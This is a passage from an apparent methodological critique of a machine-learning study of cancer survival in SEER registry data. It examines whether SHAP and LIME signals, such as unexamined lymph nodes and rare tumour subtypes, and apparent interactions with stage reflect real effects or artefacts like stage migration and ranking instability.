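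But if code 98 really were linked to a worse prognosis only in regional disease, and not in localized disease, that would count against understaging as the main explanation. Understaging should matter most among patients diagnosed with localized disease, because a missed cancerous node means they belong in the regional group. Regional patients have already been diagnosed with spread, so there is less for doctors to miss.

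The code might look weaker in localized disease for a simpler reason. Doctors can remove some very early bowel and stomach tumours through an endoscope, without taking any nodes, and these patients usually do well. The localized patients coded 98 would then include both people with tiny tumours and people too frail for an operation, and their good and bad outcomes would partly cancel out. Bundred and colleagues' data on surgical patients fit this explanation. In England, 17 percent of patients with fewer than nine nodes examined had the earliest category of invasive tumour, compared with 6 percent of those with more. The apparent dependence on stage could come entirely from differences in which patients go without an examination at each stage.

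### What happened when researchers followed up a similar signal

Researchers have argued for more than three decades about a closely related finding, that colon cancer patients live longer when pathologists examine more of their lymph nodes. Their work shows how hard it is to explain an association of this kind.

The standard advice is to examine at least 12 nodes, a figure that Bundred and colleagues trace to recommendations from a 1990 conference. In *Lymph node evaluation and survival after curative resection of colon cancer* (2007), Chang, Rodriguez-Bigas and colleagues reviewed 17 studies with 61,371 patients from nine countries. In 16 of the 17, patients with stage II cancer (no cancer found in the nodes) lived longer if they had more nodes examined. Four of the six studies with data on stage III, in which the nodes contain cancer, found the same. They concluded that the results supported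 considering node counts as a measure of the quality of care.

If examining more nodes saves lives, hospitals that examine more should have better survival. Sandra Wong and colleagues tested this the same year in more than 30,000 patients, as CancerNetwork's *Do nodal counts indicate quality colon cancer care* describes. They divided hospitals into four groups by how often each examined at least 12 nodes. Adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, the death rate in the top group was 0.95 times that in the bottom group, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.88 to 1.03. The top hospitals were also no more likely than the bottom ones to find cancer in the nodes, and they gave chemotherapy to almost the same share of patients (26 percent against 25).

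Comparing hospitals avoids much of the bias from patient selection. Within a hospital, the patients with few examined nodes may be frail or have unusual tumours. Much of the difference between hospitals comes from the habits of local surgeons and pathologists, which have less to do with how ill any one patient is. The association is strong between patients but nearly vanishes between hospitals, which suggests that the node count mostly reflects something about the patient. A small benefit is still possible, since the interval extends to a 12 percent lower death rate.

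Bundred and colleagues investigated why survival improves as more lymph nodes are examined, using data from 84,116 patients in England and 287,974 in SEER. If examining more nodes helps by revealing hidden cancer, the share of patients with at least one cancerous node should keep rising with the number examined. That share rose up to about nine nodes and then almost stopped rising. For a common category of English tumours, each node after the ninth raised it by only 0.11 percentage points. Survival kept improving well beyond nine nodes, with about a 1 percent lower death rate for each additional node, so better staging can't explain most of the benefit at higher counts.

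Their preferred explanation is that a strong immune response to the tumour makes nodes easier to find and also helps the patient survive. They didn't measure immune responses in these patients, so the idea rests on other studies, including their own earlier work, in which tumours from patients with more nodes contained more immune cells. They also repeated the hospital comparison and found ten English cancer teams whose node counts were unusually high or low for their patients. Survival under those teams was no different from elsewhere. The researchers therefore recommend using the count to inform a patient's prognosis but oppose using it to judge hospitals.

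The 12-node cutoff has also started to look doubtful. Kim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Lymph Nodes Examined as a Prognosis Factor*, found no significant difference in six-year survival between patients above and below 12 nodes at a Korean cancer centre. Patients with fewer than 20 nodes examined had a death rate 1.51 times as high as those with 20 or more. Choosing the cutoff that works best in one dataset tends to exaggerate its effect, and the ratio was smaller with the same cutoff in a Dutch registry, but at 1.25 it was still clearly above 1. The result for 12 nodes doesn't show that the old cutoff is useless, since the death-rate ratio there was 1.21 and few patients now fall below it. Poorhasani and Iancu cite this paper to support their finding about examined nodes, but it concerns how many nodes pathologists examined in patients who had surgery, so it has no bearing on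 patients who had none examined.

*Extent of Lymphadenectomy for Surgical Management of Right-Sided Colon Cancer* (2023) reports on RELARC, a trial that randomly assigned 1,072 patients in China to a standard operation or to one that removes more of the tissue containing lymph nodes. After three years, 86.1 percent of patients in the wider-surgery group were alive and free of the disease, compared with 81.9 percent in the standard group, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.06). *Studies Compare Long-Term Survival of Two Lymphadenectomy Techniques in Right-Sided Colon Cancer* (DuCoin, 2025) summarizes the five-year results, which were similar. Deaths were 26 percent less frequent after the wider operation, but the confidence interval ran from 49 percent fewer to 7 percent more.

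RELARC compared two operations and provides little evidence about node counts. According to Bundred and colleagues, the wider operation raised the median count only from 23 to 26. If each extra node went with a 1 percent lower death rate, three more nodes would lower it by about 3 percent, too small a difference for a trial of this size to realistically detect. Its patients would also have had plenty of nodes examined anyway, so the trial provides no evidence about patients who have none examined.

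### Putting code 98 through the same tests

Code 98 has been studied much less than node counts had been by 2007, when there were already 17 studies to review. Researchers could make quick progress with the data Poorhasani and Iancu already have. They could replace the codes with a yes-or-no input for whether a pathologist examined any nodes, and keep the number of positive nodes as a separate input for patients who had an examination. They could then look only at patients who had their main tumour removed. If the yes-or-no input no longer improved predictions in that group, the code was probably useful because it identified patients who had not had the operation.

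If the code did still help, researchers could next compare hospitals. NAACCR's *Data Standards and Data Dictionary* describes the positive-nodes field as partly a measure of the quality of pathology reports and the extent of surgery, so registries expect it to reflect care as well as disease. Researchers could rank hospitals by how often nodes go unexamined in patients with similar tumours and operations. Worse survival at the hospitals with the most unexamined nodes would suggest a problem with care that hospitals could try to fix. If survival were similar everywhere, that would suggest, as it did for node counts, that the code mainly identifies patients who were already likely to do badly.

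## Are the rare histologic subtypes a new signal?

The rare tumour types that stood out in distant disease are almost certainly not a new signal. They are diseases that doctors already treat differently from ordinary stomach and liver cancer. Poorhasani and Iancu interpret their prominence as a sign that tumour biology has more influence on survival in advanced disease. A simpler explanation is that very few people survive ordinary stomach or liver cancer once it has spread, so many of the survivors in the distant groups may have had a different disease.

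### The diseases behind the codes

Poorhasani and Iancu identify the subtypes only by code number. In the registry's list of valid codes (SEER, 2012), 8240 is malignant carcinoid tumour, 8970 is hepatoblastoma and 9133 is malignant epithelioid haemangioendothelioma. The American College of Surgeons' *Collaborative Stage for TNM 7* (2008) lists 8936 as gastrointestinal stromal tumour (GIST), or gastrointestinal stromal sarcoma when the behaviour digit marks it as malignant.

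| Code | Tumour | Where it stood out | How it differs from the organ's usual cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8936 | Gastrointestinal stromal tumour | Stomach, in SHAP and LIME | Grows from supporting tissue, and targeted drugs can often control it after it has spread |
| 8240 | Carcinoid, a neuroendocrine tumour | Stomach, in LIME only | Grows from hormone-producing cells, often slowly, and hormone-blocking drugs can hold it back |
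| 9133 | Epithelioid haemangioendothelioma | Liver, in SHAP and LIME | Grows from the lining of blood vessels, and some patients live for years with widespread disease |
| 8970 | Hepatoblastoma | Liver, in SHAP and LIME | Mostly affects young children, and chemotherapy often shrinks it enough for surgery |

Stomach cancers are usually adenocarcinomas, and liver cancers are usually hepatocellular carcinomas. The National Cancer Institute's classification of rare cancers puts all four flagged tumours in other categories. Stromal tumours and hepatoblastoma each have their own category, carcinoid falls under neuroendocrine tumours, and epithelioid haemangioendothelioma falls under soft tissue sarcomas. The broad categories group tumours that need the same clinical expertise and referral arrangements, so the classification reflects how doctors already divide these patients.

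Hepatoblastoma (histology code 8970) is an especially clear example of the problem. Poorhasani and Iancu don't mention an age limit, and adults very rarely get this tumour, so their liver data probably include children. A model trained on those data can learn that children with hepatoblastoma outlive adults with hepatocellular carcinoma, which oncologists already know. Age and code 8970 would also identify many of the same patients, so SHAP could divide the credit between them in more than one way.

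### Why different diseases stand out once cancer has spread

Stromal tumours show most clearly how stage affects the comparison. The table's relative survival rates, which compare patients with similar people in the general population, come from the American Cancer Society's *Survival Rates for Gastrointestinal Stromal Tumors* and SEER's *Statistics at a Glance* for stomach cancer. The last column gives the calculated share of survivors who would have stromal tumours if 2 percent of the patients at each stage had them.

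| Stage | Five-year survival, stromal tumours | Five-year survival, stomach cancer | Stromal share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | 96% | 78.1% | 2.4% |
| Regional | 87% | 39.0% | 4.4% |
| Distant | 57% | 8.1% | 12.6% |

Most patients with localized disease survive whichever tumour they have, so the type does little to identify the survivors. In distant disease, the same 2 percent of patients, those with stromal tumours, make up about an eighth of the survivors. Survival falls when either tumour spreads, but it falls much further for stomach cancer.

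The survival rates for stromal tumours cover several organs and come from patients diagnosed from 2015 to 2021, later than those in Poorhasani and Iancu's data. SEER's *Cancer of the Stomach (Invasive)* has a distant survival rate of 5.2 percent for 2007 to 2013, which is closer to their period. Using that rate would raise the stromal share of distant survivors to about 18 percent. The stomach rates probably include some stromal tumours, which would make the true survival gap between the two diseases slightly wider.

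Part of the difference in survival comes from treatment. In *Incidence and Survival Outcomes of Gastrointestinal Stromal Tumors*, Alvarez, Piazuelo and colleagues (2024) note that survival improved greatly after 2002, when doctors began using imatinib, a drug that blocks the overactive proteins that drive most stromal tumours. CancerNetwork's *Patients With Stage 4 GISTs Maintain Notable Survival Rates at 5 Years* describes an analysis of stage 4 patients in which 78.6 percent had drug treatment and 51 percent were alive after five years.

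Poorhasani and Iancu's 18 inputs include surgery and radiation but no drug treatment. All their patients were diagnosed after imatinib became available, so code 8936 partly indicates which patients could benefit from an effective drug. It also overlaps with the surgery code. In the same stage 4 analysis, about 56 percent of patients had an operation, with or without drugs, whereas surgeons seldom try to remove a stomach adenocarcinoma that has spread.

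Poorhasani and Iancu's performance figures imply that only about 185 of the 4,903 patients with distant stomach cancer survived. At a survival rate of 57 percent, about 160 patients with stromal tumours would account for half of these survivors. Poorhasani and Iancu don't report how many stromal tumours their sample included, but 160 is plausible because Alvarez and colleagues counted 1,069 distant stromal tumours of the stomach in SEER between 2000 and 2019, and the sample covers part of that period. A large share of stromal tumours among the survivors could help explain why CatBoost identified 78 percent of survivors in distant stomach cancer but only 49 percent in distant colorectal cancer.

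The distant liver results also suggest that CatBoost may have been identifying patients with rare tumour types. Its precision and recall imply that it predicted survival for roughly 35 of the 2,389 patients and was right about 30 of them. That accuracy would be difficult to achieve if everyone had hepatocellular carcinoma, but much easier if many of the 35 had hepatoblastoma or epithelioid haemangioendothelioma. Listing the tumour types and ages of those 35 patients would show whether they did.

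A more general check is to remove the four tumour types, retrain the models on the remaining patients and measure the AUC again. A sharp fall would mean that much of the original AUC came from telling different diseases apart. It would then be a poor guide to how well the models predict survival for someone with an ordinary stomach or liver cancer.

### Which way do the codes move the prediction?

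If this explanation is right, having one of these tumours should push the prediction towards survival. Poorhasani and Iancu's charts can't confirm this because they don't show the direction of effects for distant disease. A reader who sees a rare sarcoma listed as important in advanced disease could easily assume it makes the outlook worse.

The LIME chart, which covers only patients with the lowest predicted survival, is even easier to misread. Those patients are unlikely to have had a tumour type with a relatively good outlook. When a code such as 8936 appears for one of them, it is probably because the patient did *not* have a stromal tumour and its absence counted towards a prediction of death. Code 8240, for carcinoid, appears only in the LIME results, so its apparent importance may come from a patient who didn't have a carcinoid tumour.

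LIME can list a tumour type as important for a patient who doesn't have it. For a yes-or-no input, LIME's weight estimates the full difference in the prediction between having the tumour type and not having it. SHAP compares the patient with the average patient, and since almost nobody has a rare tumour type, a patient without it gets a SHAP value near zero for that input. If 1 percent of patients have the type and the model is additive, LIME's weight for a patient without it will be about a hundred times the size of the SHAP value. This difference could explain why rare subtypes are scattered across the LIME chart, although whether a type makes the top five also depends on LIME's settings for selecting inputs.

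LIME's weight may also be unreliable. If the software makes 5,000 altered copies of the patient, a tumour type with a prevalence of 1 percent will appear in only about 50. The weight depends entirely on the model's predictions for those 50 copies, many of which may describe implausible patients, such as a 75-year-old with hepatoblastoma.

Two histology codes counted slightly towards survival for the 90-year-old with localized colorectal cancer. In SEER's list, code 8020 is undifferentiated carcinoma, which is usually aggressive, and 8262 is villous adenocarcinoma. Code 8020 therefore probably counted towards survival because the patient didn't have an undifferentiated carcinoma. Code 8262 could have counted because the patient had a villous adenocarcinoma, but the published explanation doesn't show whether they did.

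### How rarity lowers a factor's global importance

The usual SHAP ranking can do the opposite and make a powerful but rare factor look minor. For a simple model, we can calculate the size of this effect exactly.

Suppose that a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, and that having a certain tumour type adds b to the prediction. If a share p of the patients have this type, its average contribution is bp. Each patient's SHAP value is their own contribution minus this average:

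- Patients with the type, a share p of the total, get b − bp = b(1 − p).
- Patients without it, a share 1 − p, get 0 − bp = −bp.

For a positive b, the mean absolute value, or global importance, is

$$p \cdot b(1-p) + (1-p) \cdot bp = 2bp(1-p)$$

A strong factor with b = 3 and a prevalence of 1 percent has a global importance of 2 × 3 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.06. A weak factor with b = 0.3 and a prevalence of 50 percent has an importance of 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15. The weak factor ranks well above the strong one, although the strong factor has ten times the effect in a patient who has it.

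These numbers are realistic for stromal tumours. If the model works in log-odds, adding 3 multiplies the odds of survival by about 20, which raises a 5 percent chance to 51 percent. Adding 0.3 raises it only to 6.6 percent. A doctor would want to know about a factor that adds 3 even if it applied to one patient in a hundred.

With b = 3, a tumour type needs a prevalence of about 2.6 percent to match the weak factor's 0.15, which means 126 patients in the distant stomach group or 62 in the distant liver group. The codes that reached the top five must therefore have had very large effects, been less rare than their names suggest, or ranked high because the other inputs contributed little. The last explanation is plausible for distant liver cancer, where only about 2 percent of patients survived and the usual factors may not distinguish well between patients.

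The formula also casts doubt on whether stromal tumours matter more in distant disease. Alvarez and colleagues counted 4,279 localized stromal tumours of the stomach, four times as many as distant ones, while Poorhasani and Iancu's localized stomach group is smaller than their distant group. The share of stromal tumours should therefore be larger in the localized group, perhaps six times that in the distant group. The survival rates in the table correspond to a log-odds effect of about 1.9 in localized disease and 2.7 in distant disease. If 12 percent of localized patients and 2 percent of distant patients had stromal tumours, the global importance the code computes for them would be about 0.40 in localized disease and 0.11 in distant disease.

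Code 8936 nevertheless appeared in the top five only for distant stomach cancer. Other inputs, such as surgery and tumour size, may have ranked higher in localized disease. Poorhasani and Iancu may also have removed many stromal tumours when they dropped patients with missing values. More than 90 percent of the gastric stromal tumours in Alvarez and colleagues' data had a grade recorded as "other or unspecified", so if Poorhasani and Iancu treated an unknown grade as missing, they could have excluded most stromal tumours. The code's absence from the localized top five therefore doesn't show that stromal tumours are unimportant in localized disease.

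### Better summaries for small groups

For a rare subtype, the most useful SHAP summary is the average signed value among the patients who have it. In the additive example this is b(1 − p) = 2.97, which is almost exactly the real effect and also shows its direction. In *Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence*, Keyl, Keyl and colleagues switched to this kind of average for rare diagnoses.

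Ranking subtypes by their largest single SHAP value is more useful for choosing which ones to check than for measuring their importance, because that value may come from one unusual patient.

It also helps to score the importance of tumour type as a whole, by adding up each patient's SHAP values across all its one-hot columns and then averaging the absolute totals over all patients. Tumour type could rank high on this score even if no individual code did. To test whether subtype matters more in distant disease, comparing this score between stages would be fairer than checking which codes made the top five.

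None of these summaries shows how certain the result is, so each should be reported with the number of patients and the number who survived. One percent of the distant liver group is 24 people. If 12 of them survived, the 95 percent confidence interval for the survival rate would run from about 31 to 69 percent.

Even a large registry can have very few patients in a subgroup. Alvarez and colleagues report that five-year relative survival for regional and distant gastric stromal tumours combined ranged from 24 percent in American Indian or Alaska Native patients to 62 percent in Asian or Pacific Islander patients. But only 19 of the 7,799 patients were American Indian or Alaska Native patients with a gastric stromal tumour at any stage. The 24 percent must therefore be based on very few patients and could easily be far from the true rate.

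A change in coding can also alter what a subtype's score means. Until recently, registries left out most stromal tumours with favourable features because pathologists classified them as benign or uncertain. The coding system's latest update, released in 2019, classifies them all as malignant. Code 8936 therefore covers more low-risk tumours in recent data than in Poorhasani and Iancu's data from 2004 to 2015. A model trained on the newer data might show a stronger link between this code and survival even if the disease and its treatment had stayed the same.

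### What would count as a new subtype signal?

A new signal would have to separate patients whom doctors now regard as having the same disease. Suppose one named variant of distant-stage stomach adenocarcinoma had a five-year survival rate of 20 percent, compared with 5 percent for the rest. The gap would be worth investigating if doctors had no reason to expect it and it remained among patients with similar age, treatment and extent of disease.

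The strength of the evidence would depend on the number of patients. If 2 of 10 patients with the variant survived, the confidence interval would run from about 6 to 51 percent, barely excluding the ordinary rate. If 20 of 100 survived, it would run from about 13 to 29 percent. Researchers would also have to allow for the number of variants they had examined. If they tested 40 variants that made no difference to survival, about two would look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. The variant would then have to show the same advantage in another registry, preferably after pathologists had re-examined the tissue to check the codes.

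Stromal tumours were once a new subtype themselves. Alvarez and colleagues recount that pathologists used to diagnose most of them as other tumours, especially smooth muscle tumours such as leiomyosarcoma. In 1998, Hirota and colleagues found that mutations in the *KIT* gene drive many of these tumours, which established them as a distinct type. Pathologists could soon identify them by staining tissue for the KIT protein, and imatinib then provided an effective treatment.

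This discovery came from laboratory work, and researchers could not have made it at the time by explaining a registry model. Before 1998, the data had no separate category for these tumours, and SHAP and LIME can attribute predictions only to the model's inputs. An explanation might have shown that the leiomyosarcoma code predicted survival differently in different patients, a possible hint that the code covered more than one disease. But much of the survival advantage appeared only after imatinib arrived, so this difference would have been weaker in the older data.

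## When does a signal really depend on stage?

Code 98 and the rare subtypes are also said to matter more at one stage than at another, which statisticians call an interaction. Poorhasani and Iancu write in their abstract that SHAP and LIME illustrated "significant feature-cancer stage interactions", but they base this on which inputs ranked in the top five in each stage's own model. An input can easily rank in the top five at one stage and not at another even when its link with survival is the same at both.

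### Why top-five lists differ between stages

Suppose that three inputs always make the top five and that four others are equally important, so chance decides which two fill the remaining places. Each of the four has a 50 percent chance of making the list in any one model, and a 37.5 percent chance (3 × 0.5³) of making it at exactly one of three stages. With four such inputs in each of three cancers, the chart would contain an average of 4.5 cases of an input that seems to matter at only one stage, although none depends on stage.

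The nine groups also differ widely in their number of survivors. Poorhasani and Iancu's performance figures imply about 10,200 in regional colorectal cancer and about 55 in distant liver cancer, so chance affects the liver ranking far more. They also chose each model's settings, such as tree depth and the weight given to each outcome, to get the best AUC, so the rankings for two stages could differ partly because their models had different settings.

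Some of this variation remains even when the data stay the same. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained models with different random seeds and compared their lists of the top five inputs. It scored each pair of lists by dividing the number of inputs they shared by the number of distinct inputs across the two, so two lists that share four inputs score 4/6, or 0.67. Two kinds of tree-based model averaged 0.80 and 0.76, so most pairs differed by one input or none. Across different types of model, the average was only 0.44, about the score for two lists that share three inputs. Freight data may behave differently from cancer data, but lists from models trained on different patients should agree less than lists from models retrained on the same data.

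Overlapping inputs are especially likely to swap ranks. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such inputs can be at once faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete. If two equally good models rely on the same two inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves the pair unordered. They found unstable rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1 percent, but inputs that carry the same information then tie, which would be correct for the two lymph node columns.

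LIME and some versions of SHAP add their own noise because they rely on random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that, for one type of model on one credit dataset, pairs of runs disagreed about a person's most important input in up to 43 percent of comparisons. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, devised tests of whether a set of top-ranked features would stay the same with more sampling. Those tests would be worth running on the LIME chart, although they cannot correct for how few patients it is based on.

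A study of students in India and Japan shows that unequal group sizes can mislead. In *Do machine learning models really encode cross-cultural lifestyle-health differences?*, Takaoka, Ruban and colleagues (2026) reanalysed their own data after a preliminary analysis had suggested that different factors drove health risks in the two countries. The data covered 482 Indian students but only 70 Japanese students. The researchers drew 70 Indian students at random, retrained the model that predicted stress, and repeated this 300 times. Every input's importance in the Japanese data fell within the range from these small Indian samples, except for one food category with almost no importance. The researchers withdrew the claim of a cultural difference but noted that 70 students were too few to rule one out.

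The same check would work for cancer stages. Researchers could repeatedly draw samples of 2,389 patients, the size of the distant group, from the 6,791 with localized liver cancer and see how often the top five changed. They should also match the number of survivors, because each localized sample would still contain far more than the distant group's 55.

### How sorting patients by stage changes the associations

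An input's global importance depends on both how strongly it affects the prediction and how much it varies. In a linear model, this importance equals the size of the input's weight times the average distance of patients' values from the mean. Extension codes can vary less among localized patients, whose tumours haven't grown beyond the organ. If they varied half as much as they do in regional disease, extension would have half the importance, even if each step up the scale had the same effect at both stages.

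Sorting patients by stage can change what a column measures. Localized patients have no known cancer in their nodes, so their nodes-positive column mostly records whether a pathologist examined any nodes. In regional disease, the column mixes that information with real counts of cancerous nodes. Comparing the column's rank at the two stages therefore means comparing two different inputs.

Selecting patients by stage can also create associations. A cancer counts as regional if it has grown directly beyond the organ or reached nearby nodes. Regional patients with clear nodes must therefore have a tumour that has grown beyond the organ, whereas those with cancerous nodes may not. Among regional patients, clear nodes are thus associated with greater extension beyond the organ, even if the opposite is true among all patients. The same collider bias made older age look protective in the simulated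 kidney patients.

Unexamined nodes can also affect which stage a patient is assigned. *What is your count?*, a study of 2,028 colorectal operations, explains that poor sampling of nodes leads to under-staging. When doctors examine more nodes, some patients move from the localized group to the regional one. These patients have a worse outlook than most localized patients but a better one than most regional patients, so average survival improves in both groups without anybody living longer. Researchers call this stage migration, or the Will Rogers phenomenon. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* traces the name to the humorist's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

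In a hypothetical example of this with code 98, two groups of 1,000 patients have the same disease and survival, but pathologists examine the nodes in only one group.

| Patients in each group | Five-year survival | Stage if nodes examined | Stage if not examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with no spread | 90% | Localized | Localized |
| 250 with hidden cancer in the nodes | 60% | Regional | Localized |
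| 150 with spread visible on a scan | 30% | Regional | Regional |

In each group, 735 of the 1,000 patients survive. Now compare them by recorded stage:

| Recorded stage | Survival, nodes examined | Survival, nodes not examined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localized | 90.0% | 81.2% | 8.8 points |
| Regional | 48.8% | 30.0% | 18.8 points |
| Both together | 73.5% | 73.5% | None |

Patients with unexamined nodes do worse at both stages, although the examination itself did not affect survival. The gap is about twice as large in regional disease because patients without a node examination are assigned to that stage only if their spread is visible. Models trained separately on each stage would associate code 98 (no nodes examined) with death, and SHAP values would accurately reflect that association.

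Recombining the two stages removes the effect. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, which examines a quality standard for lung cancer surgery, likewise notes that stage migration can bias registry analyses split by stage but not analyses of survival in the whole cohort. *Will Rogers revisited* reports that, in 3,592 people with colorectal cancer, node counts were linked to survival in the whole population as well as within stages, so migration could not fully explain the link. Nobody has yet published the equivalent result for code 98 in Poorhasani and Iancu's patients, although their data would allow it.

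Stage migration may be modest when surgeons remove at least some nodes. According to *The new TNM classification of lymph node metastasis minimises stage migration problems*, 9.6 percent of stomach cancer patients in Verona would have dropped one node category if pathologists had seen only the nodes closest to the stomach. Most would still have had cancerous nodes detected, so they would have stayed in the regional group. Only 3.8 percent of those in the lowest positive category would have been classed as having none. But doctors could miss many more cancerous nodes if even the nearest ones weren't examined.

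### The same gap on different scales

Whether a factor matters more at one stage can depend on how researchers measure the difference. In the example above, the gap in percentage points is larger in regional disease. The odds ratio for death with unexamined nodes is nearly the same at both stages (about 2.1 in localized disease and 2.2 in regional disease). The approximate hazard ratio is larger in localized disease (2.0 against 1.7). A researcher could therefore accurately report that the signal is stronger in regional disease, about equally strong at both stages, or stronger in localized disease.

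Yang and colleagues compared registry patients with and without missing data, and their two-year survival figures show this in real patients. If one group's death rate is a constant multiple of the other's, the hazard ratio equals the logarithm of survival among patients with missing data divided by the logarithm of survival among those with complete data.

| Lung cancer | Complete data | Missing data | Gap | Approximate hazard ratio |
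|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-metastatic | 63.2% | 51.5% | 11.7 points | 1.45 |
| Metastatic | 15.0% | 13.1% | 1.9 points | 1.07 |

The gap almost disappears in metastatic disease, but it would have shrunk somewhat even if the hazard ratio were the same in both groups. So few patients with metastatic disease survive two years that a ratio of 1.45 would produce a gap of only 8.6 points. The choice of scale therefore accounts for about 3 of the 10 points by which the gap narrows. The rest is a real difference between the groups, since the hazard ratio is also lower in metastatic disease.

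The larger gap in non-metastatic disease may still not be an effect of stage. The non-metastatic group combines stages I to III, and by Yang and colleagues' counts, 43 percent of its patients with missing data had stage III disease, compared with 28 percent of those with complete data. This imbalance could explain part of the larger gap, since the metastatic group contains only the most advanced stage and has no comparable imbalance. Poorhasani and Iancu's regional group is also broad, ranging from tumours that have just grown through the organ wall to those with many cancerous nodes.

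In breast and prostate cancer, the gap is instead larger in metastatic disease, at 4.5 points versus 0.4 in non-metastatic breast cancer and 16.7 versus 1.1 in prostate cancer. A constant hazard ratio would also make the gap grow with stage here, because almost everyone with early disease survives two years whether or not their records are complete. If two-year survival with complete data were 95 percent in non-metastatic breast cancer and 65 percent in metastatic, a hazard ratio of 1.08 would give gaps of 0.4 and 2.2 points. About half of the 4.5-point gap could therefore arise even if the hazard ratio were the same at both stages.

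A reversal is more convincing because changing the scale cannot remove it. If a factor is associated with better survival at one stage and worse survival at another, the reversal appears whether the effect is measured in percentage points, odds or hazard ratios.

### Testing the difference in one model

The direct way to test for stage dependence is to fit one model to patients at all stages and include a term for the interaction. For code 98 in localized and regional disease, a logistic regression would look like this:

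$$\text{log-odds of death} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 N + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 (N \times R) + \text{other factors}$$

N is 1 if no nodes were examined, and R is 1 if the disease is regional. Having no nodes examined adds β₁ to the log-odds in localized disease and β₁ + β₃ in regional disease. The code matters more in regional disease if β₃ is above zero, and the model gives a margin of error for β₃. Surgery and other factors that overlap with the code need their own interaction terms with stage, or β₃ could pick up a stage-dependent effect of surgery. More flexible models can learn interactions without having them specified in advance, as Keyl and colleagues' pan-cancer model did, but those interactions need testing too.

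Testing whether a factor's effect differs between stages requires a lot of data. If two stages have equal numbers of patients and similar survival, the standard error of the difference between a factor's effects in them is about twice that of its overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many patients.

In colon cancer, the prognostic effect of which side the tumour is on probably does depend on stage. Hu and colleagues compared left-sided and right-sided tumours using stage-specific survival models built from SEER data. After adjustment for about 14 other factors, such as age, grade and treatment, patients with left-sided tumours had a higher risk of dying from the cancer than those with right-sided tumours in stages I and II (hazard ratio 1.17, 95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.24), but a lower risk in stage III (0.84,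 0.80 to 0.88).

Because the two estimates come from different patients, the interaction is easy to calculate as the ratio of the hazard ratios, 1.170 / 0.836 = 1.40, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.30 to 1.51. Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. Stage migration alone would not produce the reversal either, because it improves apparent survival at both stages for whichever side is examined more thoroughly. It could do so only if there were also a real difference between the sides, and Hu and colleagues adjusted for the number of nodes examined.

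A model for all stages that gives tumour side a single effect would largely miss this. The weighted average of the two hazard ratios is about 0.96, so side would appear to have almost no effect. Hu and colleagues' pooled model had this limitation because its 15 inputs included side but no interaction between side and stage. In their SEER validation data, its concordance index was 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the stage I/II model and 0.74 for the stage III model.

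These results are weaker evidence for separate models than they seem, because each index comes from a different set of patients, and some sets are harder to rank than others. A fair comparison would add the missing interaction term to the pooled model, then run it and the stage III model on the same stage III patients. If the pooled model then did as well, the separate models would have no advantage in prediction, and the interaction term would provide a direct test of whether the effect differs by stage.

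### Margins of error for ranks

Researchers who prefer rankings can still show how uncertain those rankings are. In *Psychological factors demonstrate the largest incremental predictive value*, a study of repeat knee injuries, researchers resampled their patients 500 times, retrained the model each time and counted how often each input reached the top five. If the same method were applied to cancer stages, an input that reached the top five in 55 percent of the regional lists and 45 percent of the localized ones would be a poor candidate for a stage-dependent signal, even if the original lists included it for only one stage.

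Retraining matters because a new sample of patients can change a model considerably. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, used data on 4,434 people from the Framingham Heart Study. On average, an ordinary neural network's predicted risk of heart disease differed by almost 9 percentage points from the median prediction of networks trained on resampled data.

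Turning resampled ranks into confidence intervals is harder than it looks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, found in simulations that the obvious method, taking the middle 95 percent or so of the resampled ranks, often gave intervals that missed the true ranks. Their alternative works as follows:

1. Compare the importance of every pair of inputs with a paired test.
2. Correct the results for the number of tests, which for 17 inputs means 136 pairs.
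3. Count how many inputs each one clearly beats and how many clearly beat it.

If four of the other 16 inputs are clearly more important than tumour size and nine are clearly less important, tumour size ranks somewhere from 5 to 8. A top-five list made this way can contain more than five inputs, because it includes every input that might belong there. The basic version treats the model as fixed and accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of patients whose predictions are explained. Neuhof and Benjamini also show how to account for differences in training, by retraining the model many times and treating each model's importance scores as one observation.

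### Judging a claim of stage dependence

Trial researchers have faced a similar problem for decades, since they often want to know whether a treatment works better for some patients than for others. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues turned 36 criteria from earlier publications into a short questionnaire called ICEMAN (*Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, 2020). It applies to treatment effects in randomized trials and meta-analyses, so using it for prognostic factors is an analogy. Four of its five questions for trials carry over well. The other, about cut points in continuous variables, doesn't apply because stage is already categorical.

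| Question | Code 98 in regional disease | Side of the colon in stages I/II and III |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers predict the direction in advance? | No, they noticed the pattern in their results | Yes, earlier studies had found it |
| Does earlier evidence support it? | They cite none for a difference between stages | Yes, from the United States, Canada and Japan |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | They report no test | Yes, by the calculation above |
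| Did they examine few candidates, or correct for the number? | No, they ranked all the inputs in nine groups | Yes, they focused on one factor |

ICEMAN ends with an overall rating, from very low (less than a 25 percent chance that the difference is real) to high (more than 75 percent). Code 98 would probably rate very low. The side of the colon would rate much higher, although Hu and colleagues' study of 809 hospital patients in Xi'an was too small to be conclusive. Its differences went in the same directions but were not statistically significant.

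Even if Poorhasani and Iancu had tested every interaction, the number of tests would matter. Comparing localized disease with each of the other two stages, for 17 inputs and three cancers, takes 102 tests. If nothing depended on stage, about five would still be statistically significant at the 5 percent level by chance. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, a simple correction, would require a P value below 0.0005.

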